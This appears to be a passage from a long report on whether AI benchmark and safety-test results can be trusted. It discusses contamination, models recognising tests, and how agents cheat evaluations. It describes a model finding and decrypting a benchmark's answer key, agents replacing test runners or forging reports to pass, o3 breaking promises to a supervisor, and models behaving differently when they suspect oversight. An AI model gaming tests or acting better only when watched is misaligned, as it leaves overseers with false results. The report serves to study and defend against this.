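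This limits how much a buyer can learn from a good line. The ImageNet line covers classifiers from about 20% to 83% accuracy, so it is good for predicting that PNASNet will beat AlexNet on similar data, but it is little help in ranking two models half a point apart. Near the top of some leaderboards, there may be no order to carry over to new inputs. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 29 pairs of leading entries on SWE-bench Verified and found too little evidence to rank one entry above the other in any pair.

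### Fresh and altered problems for language models

Outsiders rarely know what a language model was trained on, so they can't say which inputs are new to it. They usually compare its scores on published items with its scores on altered items, newly written ones, or ones dated after training ended.

The best-known early comparisons used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, while Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the wording and numbers of existing ones to make GSM-Symbolic. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) repeated both tests on newer models and again found that scores dropped.

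Altering a problem can make it harder by accident. *RePro* (2026) rewrote problems from MATH, a more difficult set, and verified the new ones with formal proofs. The drops in accuracy were almost unrelated to changes in wording, length or numbers, but they tended to be slightly larger when the rewritten problem needed a longer solution. Some models did better on the rewritten set. The presence or absence of a drop on altered items therefore doesn't prove whether a model memorised the originals.

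Comparisons by date give mixed results. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports lower marks for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 on competition problems released after their training data ended. Contamination or difficulty with unfamiliar problems could explain the lower marks. The mix of competitions could also contribute, since average marks ranged from 1.26 to 3.09 depending on the source.

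*EternalMath* (2026) derives problems from research papers and found a negligible difference in scores between problems from papers published before and after December 2025. It treats this as conclusive evidence against widespread memorisation, which seems too strong. A model may have read the older papers, but it had no obvious chance to read the benchmark's questions about them. The result shows that exposure to the papers helped little, but not how much exposure to the questions would help.

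The evidence is weaker for coding agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rates the evidence from GSM1k as strong, but the evidence from newer sets of date-stamped software repairs, such as SWE-rebench, as only "directional".

A private split, made of unpublished items from the same writers, is a cleaner check for memorisation because its items should be as hard as the published ones. But, like the held-out X-rays in the pneumonia study, it doesn't test a change of inputs, so it can miss a shortcut that works on both sets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows this with classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Holding out whole datasets, instead of random items from every dataset, exposed a gap of 8.4 points for a classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B, and none of seven standard remedies closed it.

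Models sometimes keep the same ranking even when their scores drop a lot. On *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language teaching, nine models each scored roughly 12 to 15 points lower on a harder subset and stayed in exactly the same order. But the subset is part of the full test, so the two rankings had to agree to some extent. Scores can also fall much more sharply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models that succeeded half the time on software tasks of two and a half hours succeeded less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks.

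### How to read a drop

When a score falls on new items, the model itself hasn't changed. Its old score may have depended on memorised answers, the new items may be harder, the grader may be different, or the model's ability may not extend to the new items. Changing one thing at a time helps to separate these causes. In this invented example, each test has 500 items:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
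|---|---|---|
| Old items, old grader | 80% | 80% |
| Same answers, new grader | 77% | 77% |
| Old items with altered names and numbers, new grader | 76% | 63% |
| Newly written items, new grader | 67% | 54% |

A's score fell by 13 points between the first and last rows and B's by 26, but those two rows alone don't show why. In the second row, the new grader scores the old answers 3 points lower for both models. Altering the items then lowers A's score by 1 point and B's by 14. The margin of error on each of these differences is about 6 points, so altering the items may not have lowered A's score at all, but it almost certainly lowered B's.

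B may have memorised answers, or it may depend on familiar wording. An evaluator could give the same two sets to a model that finished training before the old items became public. If that model also loses 14 points, the altered items are probably harder and A is unusually good at them. If it loses almost nothing, memorisation is the more likely explanation for B's drop.

Both models lose another 9 points on the newly written items, which suggests that these items are harder. Giving both sets to people would test this. If people's scores also fall, the new items are harder in general. If people do equally well on both sets, the new items probably require something that the models lack and the old items didn't test.

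### Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against relying on benchmark gains. It uses a natural experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, comparing the same developers' work with and without the model. Fable 5 led by about 11 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software tasks, but the developers' pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) were no more likely to be merged with Fable 5 than without it. Merge rates also did not rise across several model upgrades that raised benchmark scores by 5 to 18 points.

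One explanation the study offers is that the older models could already do most of the tasks developers gave them. Suppose an older model solves 59% of a benchmark's tasks and a newer one solves 70%. If the older model solves 95% of a company's easier tasks, the skill-and-difficulty model predicts that the newer one would solve about 97%. The benchmark would have ranked the two correctly, but the newer model's lead would shrink from 11 points to about 2, which is hard to detect in merge rates.

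The study acknowledges that the merge rate is also an imperfect measure of productivity. It would stay flat if developers gave the better model harder jobs, or if they got the same changes merged with less rework. So the result is good evidence that an 11-point lead doesn't lead to 11 points more merged work, but weaker evidence that the better model made no difference.

The case that good scores do survive rests on comparisons between tests. *TRUEBench* (2025) scored 31 models on requests typical of an office assistant, and scores on two older benchmarks correlated well with the results, with R² values of 0.83 and 0.73. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ranked 16th and 19th on the older benchmarks but 9th on TRUEBench. TRUEBench is also a benchmark, so it can't show that the models helped anyone get more work done.

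*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) tests models on questions from actual users, though an AI judge scores the answers. For 20 kinds of work activity, model rankings on real and synthetic questions had an average correlation of 0.67. Rankings on synthetic questions about two different sets of activities correlated more strongly, at 0.86. The source of the questions may therefore affect rankings more than their subject does, although noise in small tests could also have lowered the first correlation.

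The form of the task seems to matter too. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tried to predict how well models would do on SWE-bench Verified by testing versions of them from before the final stages of training. Tests built from recordings of agents working on other software tasks predicted the models' ranking with a correlation of up to 0.96, but bounded code benchmarks did not predict it.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A set of 31 models includes weak and strong ones, which almost any sensible test can tell apart. The developers in the natural experiment switched between two strong models, on tasks that both could perhaps do. A company choosing between two such models could randomly assign its own tasks to them and record how much time and rework each task needs and whether the change gets merged.

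## Do models act differently when they recognise a test?

Test inputs differ from those in ordinary use, even when they closely resemble real work. If a model can tell the two apart, it may behave differently during the test, and its results may not predict what users will see.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes for real use and 1% of those it takes for a test. If it recognises 99% of test items and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, it will misbehave in about 1.0% of the test and 4.8% of real use. In general,

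rate in use − rate in test = (a − b) × (q − p),

where a and b are the shares of test items and of real requests that the model takes for tests, p is its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is being tested, and q is its rate when it doesn't. The formula ignores every other difference between the two sets of inputs. The gap is zero if the model can't tell tests from use, or if telling them apart makes no difference to what it does. It can also be negative, since a model might behave worse in a test because nothing in it has real consequences.

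A model may mention the test in its reasoning, but it can also recognise a test, or act on that recognition, without saying so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the abilities to recognise a test, act on the recognition and control it vary independently.

### Can models tell tests from real use?

The usual way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUC, the measure used earlier for the X-ray classifiers, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in the same way on 746 transcripts. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of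 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the older ones tested from the same company.

When models seem to recognise a test, they may sometimes be recognising something else, as the X-ray classifier recognised the hospital. Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts from all six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, and the model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings, when it should have accounted for none. The wording of the question also affects the judgement. GPT-5.4 classified transcripts from two benchmarks as tests at most 5% of the time when asked about the motive behind them, but more than 89% of the time when asked about their origin.

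Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids the assumption by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, which could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models. But this method requires access to a model's internals, and the activations can contain information that the model doesn't use.

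### The BrowseComp case

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that a model had recognised a test without being asked to and acted on it. The test was BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model, after hundreds of failed searches, began to suspect that such a specific question came from a benchmark. It went through candidate benchmarks, identified BrowseComp, and found and decrypted the answer key. It did this in two of the 1,266 tasks, checking the recovered answer with an ordinary web search in one and submitting it directly in the other.

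Opus 4.6 tried the same strategy in sixteen other tasks, but technical obstacles stopped it. Recognising the test didn't always help, because in four cases the model looked for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer. Anthropic doesn't class the behaviour as an alignment failure, since nobody had restricted how the model could search.

The effect on the score was tiny. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company flagged 11 suspect answers from the multi-agent setup and reran those tasks. The model got 8 of them right on the rerun, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

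The link between recognition and behaviour is unusually clear here, because the model could hardly have looked for BrowseComp's answers without working out that BrowseComp was the test. It used that knowledge to raise its score on a capability test. In safety tests, the worry is that a model behaves better because it thinks someone is watching. This is much harder to establish, because a refusal looks the same whatever the reason for it.

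### What models write about being tested

Evaluators therefore search the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it answers, for remarks about being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), compared such remarks with recognition on request for OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Trace discusses grading or oversight |
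|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-Bench software repairs | 100% | 29.1% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 61.9% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every AIME transcript as a test but seldom wrote about grading while solving the problems. It may have considered grading without writing about it, or not considered it at all.

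The best-known figures come from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The study covered part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. In safety tests, the share of reasoning traces that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no safety tasks of that kind. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined the same run further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They counted any reasoning about grading or oversight that wasn't part of the task's scenario, which they call metagaming. In one test, metagaming increased while the traces stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

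In another test, they told the model that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. The model then mentioned being evaluated more often as training went on, but not when they said that a score below the threshold would block deployment. It evidently considered the test more when it had a reason to underperform.

Models didn't reliably behave better when they talked more about oversight. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, it reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but its rate of misbehaviour showed no net change. In a test that tempted models to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of this run to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Safety training may have taught o3 to be honest or to stop writing about its graders, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell which.

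That ambiguity also affects the newest models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 describes test awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". The trade news site Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. A lower figure for a later model would not necessarily be good news, since OpenAI's safety overview for Astra warns that models of its class could evade monitors of the reasoning trace when instructed to.

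### Changing what a model believes

To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to change only the awareness. One method is to edit the model's trace. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes how Apollo and OpenAI deleted remarks about being tested and had the model continue. It then acted covertly more often, and it did so less often when they inserted such remarks into traces that lacked them. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which the same kind of edit had at most small effects. Deleting a sentence doesn't remove whatever led the model to write it, so a small effect doesn't prove that awareness is harmless.

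Another method is to suppress the internal activations associated with awareness of being tested. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model might therefore be easier to misuse in practice than in tests. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation. The model may spot misuse partly by noticing that a request seems staged, and this would protect it in real use too.

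Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards by training copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. They did this rather than state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might take the statement for a trap and do what it thought the evaluators wanted. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences.

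Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, on a task it could finish only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint of the o3 training run | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Setting the grader's wishes against the leadership's rules out the possibility that a model follows one party because it assumes the other agrees. Models tended to make this assumption in preliminary experiments that described only one party's wishes. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse it, and adopted it.

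Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please users, the grader and the leadership. It identified the right party for all three on short programming tasks, but on three other tests it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On a harmless question of coding style, the grader's supposed preference shifted this model's choices by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

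This is the best causal evidence of the three, because the two copies differ only in what they read. However, both versions of the documents also lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because they kept mentioning honesty. The trend also comes from a single training run. Finally, Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader rewards but never removed the grader, so it is still an inference that such a model would be less honest when it thinks nobody is checking.

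### Tests built from real use

The most direct way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. AI graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. The model often recognised ordinary tests from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

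In that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment. A new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations, and it might notice the difference. Li and colleagues replaced as many as nine of the final messages, and judges still rated conversations from different models differently.

Developers can check this kind of test after release by comparing its forecasts with what the model does in use. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases. A set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted it in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as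 if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real software.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had another AI model invent the tools' responses. When that model had the original conversation, the matching version of the code and records of earlier responses, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks this way before releasing Astra, and that Astra produced about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

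Outside evaluators don't have such records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public conversations as a substitute. In tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from a public collection were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own data.

Ordinary conversations also offer few opportunities for serious failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so evaluators still have to stage rare situations and make them convincing. Hobbhahn says this is now a separate phase of building a test. Even accurate details can make a test unconvincing. OpenAI's o4-mini did not accept that it could have a successor called o4 or o5, so Apollo had to rewrite the scenario to match the model's mistaken assumptions.

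### Can tests stay hidden from better models?

Making tests more realistic may help only temporarily. Li and colleagues found that newer models were better at recognising tests, and Hobbhahn expects this awareness to keep growing as models become more capable. He also worries that every remedy might make awareness less visible without reducing it.

Ivanov, a researcher who builds such tests, argues in a forum comment that it is acceptable for models to suspect a test everywhere, as long as they can't tell tests from use. In the formula above, a then equals b and the gap vanishes, however large both are. But a model that behaves well only because it always suspects a test might stop behaving well once it finds convincing evidence that a situation is real, which is most likely to happen in use.

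Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what the right result looked like because they had created the difference themselves. With Opus 4.6, suppression made the model mention being tested less often but, on Mowshowitz's reading, reduced its unspoken awareness much less.

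Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable each safety test is alongside its result. This would help readers interpret results like those on OpenAI's launch page for Astra. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs and Astra in none. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may have recognised the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess an Anthropic model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

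## How can cheating be prevented, found and counted?

Evaluators can't easily stop a model from recognising a test, but they control most of what it can do during one. They can keep solutions out of the model's reach so that it can't copy them, and run the grader on another machine so that the model can't change it.

### Keeping answers and graders out of reach

Cursor, which sells a coding agent, measured how much a sealed environment changes scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the agent had looked up the known fix in 63% of the runs that passed. Cursor then repeated the test after removing each project's history and blocking network access except for installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model,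 Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, so the restrictions probably did little to hinder honest work.

Blocking particular sites leaves the rest of the web open. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version that blocks five GitHub addresses, and warns that the fix may not be comprehensive. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, let the agent connect only to the model that runs it.

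The grader needs protection too. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the same sandbox (an isolated computing environment) the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could pass without changing the project's code, by replacing the program that runs the tests with one that always reports success. They now save the agent's changes to the code, apply them to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests on that. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs. If any tests don't run, the agent scores zero for that step.

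Hidden test cases catch special-casing, because code written only to fit the visible cases will fail on others. But the hidden cases have to follow from the instructions. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 141 of the original 731 tasks, mainly because the tests required something the instructions didn't mention, so a solution that followed the instructions could fail. They accepted new instructions only after a second engineer had solved the task from the text alone.

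Two quick checks catch gross errors in a grader. A submission that changes nothing should fail every task, and the reference solution should always pass. All 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 meet both conditions. Evaluators can then try nonsense answers and deliberate attacks, as *Multi-step SWE* did.

Agents may still try to cheat in a sealed environment that prevents them from succeeding. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave models difficult software repairs without access to the network or the project's later history. Nearly all of the models still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks and rarely on easy ones. Gui defines cheating broadly, and some of those searches may have been innocent. Even so, evaluators who want to know how honest a model is should count failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones.

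### Attacking the benchmark first

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to attack benchmarks before anyone relies on their scores. BenchJack first works out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then looks for eight kinds of flaw that Wang and colleagues compiled from past incidents. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure. The exploit must score as high as possible without solving any task, using only the information and actions available to a model during the test.

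The table shows in how many of the ten benchmarks each flaw enabled the main exploit. The numbers add up to more than ten because four of the exploits combined two flaws.

| Flaw | What it allows | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | The agent alters programs that the grader uses | 4 |
| Grader trusts output that the agent can influence | The agent forges a test report | 4 |
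| Answers come with the test | The agent reads the reference solution | 2 |
| Grader runs the agent's code or data | The submission takes control of the grader | 2 |
| Weak text matching | An answer passes because it contains a keyword | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | An easier achievement earns full marks | 1 |
| AI judge reads unfiltered text | An answer includes instructions to the judge | 0 |
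| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights or open internet access | 0 |

The exploits achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, all it took was a nine-line file that the testing program loaded automatically and that changed every result to a pass. Wang and colleagues counted 219 flaws in all, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how insecure a benchmark is, since one flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that each affect a single task.

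These scores show how many points an exploit could gain, not how often agents cheat. BenchJack searched for exploits with access to the benchmark's code, whereas an agent taking the test has tasks to complete and may never see how the grader works.

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs blocked almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Where the agent and the grader ran in the same process, for example, the repairs were easy to bypass because the fault was in the basic design. On those four, which were better designed, three rounds of attack and repair brought the exploitable share below 10%, and on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, it reached zero.

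A score of zero means that BenchJack found no working exploit, but a better attacker might find one. The attacker and the repairer also ran on the same coding agent, Claude Code, so they may have missed the same flaws. A grader that rejected every submission would also score zero, so evaluators should rerun the reference solutions after each repair.

### Checklists and official guidance

Wang and colleagues turned their list of flaws into 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The older Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), covers more than security. It asks for two kinds of validity:

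- **Task validity** means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the test should measure. An agent that copies a published fix breaks this condition.
- **Outcome validity** means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. An agent that disables a failing test breaks this one.

The rest of the checklist concerns what developers report about their benchmark. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, the developers apply the checklist to their own benchmark. They keep the test data away from the agent trying to improve a scientific model, and a separate agent calculates the score using standard code. Another agent reads each run for signs of gaming. They also disclose that their main gap under the checklist is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

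In the United States, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing leaked solutions, protecting the files used for scoring and adding hidden checks. It advises evaluators to state every rule they intend to enforce, and no others. CAISI used to forbid agents to look up any additional information about the vulnerability they were supposed to exploit. It now lets them read the target's source code, as human researchers often do, but not published analyses of the vulnerability. CAISI's parent institute, NIST, is also preparing broader voluntary guidance, and CAISI invited comments on a first draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, until 31 March 2026.

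### The cost of cutting off the network

Programmers often look things up online, so a test without internet access may underestimate how useful an agent would be at work. In CAISI's tests, agents mostly used the internet to install software, and in cybersecurity tasks they also consulted documentation and a public database of factored numbers. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, while its cybersecurity tests let agents install software and visit a list of approved sites.

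But full access can be unrealistic too, because the bugs in SWE-bench Pro have published fixes and a company's new bug does not. The most realistic test would let the agent use everything except the solution, but that is hard to arrange when the solution might be on thousands of pages. Jain notes that open access may be legitimate if the test is meant to measure how well an agent uses the information around it. An evaluator could also run the same tasks with and without access and report both scores, although the gap between them would reflect both cheating and honest research.

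### Planting loopholes

Evaluators can make some cheating easy to detect by planting the opportunity themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does this with text games such as Wordle, in which a player has a few guesses to find a hidden word. The agent can also access a simulated file system, where one file contains the answer. The game doesn't require the agent to open that file, and a program records a hack if it does. Other games contain an exploitable bug, or a file that reveals or changes its opponent's instructions.

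Across 21 games, 12 models hacked in 17.2% of runs on average, with individual models ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate on one kind of loophole was a poor predictor of its rate on another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer but exploited bugs in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs and altered them in 5.7%.

A program returns the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it detects actions and can't detect the reason for them. An agent might open a file while exploring, and a weak model might trigger a bug by accident. Like CheatBench, a program also misses any exploit its designers didn't plant.

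### Reading the transcripts

To find other kinds of cheating, people or AI models have to read the transcripts, the logs of what an agent wrote and did during each run. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute increasingly uses transcripts alongside pass rates. Transcripts can also show that an agent failed because its setup wasn't good enough, which a pass rate can't show.

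CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes an AI reviewer that uses three models. Each model receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. Each then rates its confidence from 1 to 10 that the agent cheated, and CAISI counts cases with an average of at least 5. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, then had people check the results and refine the rules. Supplying the intended solution helped considerably, because the reviewers had been mistaking legitimate but unusual solutions for cheating.

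Cursor hid from its auditor whether each run had passed, which keeps the auditor from treating success as a sign of cheating. CAISI included the result because its reviewers needed to separate successful cheating from failed attempts and struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded. The distinction made a large difference in CAISI's results. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the test files in 8 of 498 tasks and gained nothing, because the grader restored the files before scoring. It passed 5 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have worked as a real fix.

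AI reviewers also miss some cheating. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such reviewer cleared 33 of 505 confirmed cases.

### Three ways to score a cheated run

Evaluators who find cheated runs can count them as failures, discard them or accept them as successes, and the choice can greatly change the result. METR (2026) tried all three when it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time.

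| Treatment of cheated runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Accept as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

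Each treatment assumes something about how the agent would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would have failed them all, and accepting them assumes that it would have passed them all. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on those runs as on the others, which is unlikely if agents cheat more when the work is hard. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, most models hacked more often as the puzzles became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Thaman's harder task variants also led to more hacking.

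An invented example shows the resulting bias. An agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Without cheating, it would solve 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. But it cheats on 10 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, and passes all 70.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Honest passes | 81 | 12 | 93 |
| Score if cheated runs count as failures | 81% | 12% | 46.5% |
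| Score if evaluators discard them | 90% | 30% | 71.5% |
| Score if evaluators accept them | 91% | 72% | 81.5% |

Discarding the cheated runs gives 71.5%, above the true 60%, because most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks. The evaluator can correct this by calculating the score separately for each difficulty and then averaging 90% and 30%. But that works only if the agent's cheating didn't depend on whether it could have solved the particular task. If it cheated on the hard tasks where it was stuck, the 30% would be too high as well. If it cheated on tasks it could easily have solved, discarding those runs could make the score too low.

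Separating tasks by difficulty also requires some runs without cheating at each level. METR's method already accounts for task length, but discarding the cheated runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This partly explains why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

Repeating the cheated tasks in a sealed environment gives better evidence than any of the three rules. Dan and colleagues report that a model had copied published fixes on 351 tasks that it passed, and that it still passed 237 of them when GitHub was blocked. Counting all 351 as failures would have badly underestimated the model, and accepting them all would have overestimated it. Cursor's figures show a similar underestimate. If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes count as failures, its score drops from 87.1% to about 32%, far below the 73.0% it achieved in the sealed version.

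When runs can't be repeated, the best choice depends on how much cheating there was. CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs when they are rare and marking them as failures when they are common. If 1% of runs involve cheating, the three rules can't differ by more than about a point. If 35% do, as in the example, evaluators should publish the scores under both extreme rules. Apart from sampling error, the score without cheating lies between them, provided that the reviewers found all the cheating.

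### Correcting for what the detector gets wrong

Reviewers seldom find all of it. Two numbers describe their mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of cheated runs that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of honest runs that it leaves alone. If c is the true share of cheated runs, then

flagged share = c × sensitivity + (1 − c) × (1 − specificity).

The first part comes from real cheating and the second from false alarms. Solving for c gives

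c = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 200 of 1,000 runs. The estimated cheating rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 17.6%. About 41 of the flagged runs would involve no cheating, and the detector would have missed about 18 runs that did. If new exploits have reduced the sensitivity to 60%, the estimated rate for the same 200 flags rises to 27.3%, and the number of missed runs rises to about 109.

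We can't tell from the number of flags which of these is true, and the number can fall even when cheating rises. If the flagged share fell from 20% to 15% while sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the estimated rate would rise slightly, from 17.6% to 18.2%. METR raises a similar concern that if future models show much less undesirable behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

Evaluators can check for a loss of sensitivity by having people read a random sample of the runs that the detector didn't flag. In the example, a sample of 100 would contain about 2 cheated runs if sensitivity were still 90%, but about 14 if it had dropped to 60%. Testing the detector only on confirmed cases is less informative, because those cases leave out cheating that nobody has recognised. Testing it on planted loopholes has the same weakness if new models use other exploits.

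A detector's false-alarm rate matters most when cheating is rare. Huang and colleagues tested their AI reviewer on 102 honest submissions and it flagged none of them, but the 95% interval includes false-alarm rates of up to 3.6%. Suppose a detector with the same test result and 90% sensitivity flags 4% of runs. The true cheating rate would be 4.4% if the detector never flags honest runs, but only 0.5% if it flags 3.6% of them. An evaluator would need to test it on many more honest examples to distinguish these cases.

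The correction also widens the margin of error. With 200 flags in 1,000 runs, the margin on the flagged share is about ±2.5 points. Dividing by 0.85 makes it ±2.9 points, and dividing by 0.55, as the lower sensitivity requires, makes it ±4.5. Uncertainty about the sensitivity and specificity would widen the margin further. The correction estimates how many runs involved cheating but doesn't identify the missed ones, so an evaluator still can't tell which individual passes to trust.

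### What to disclose

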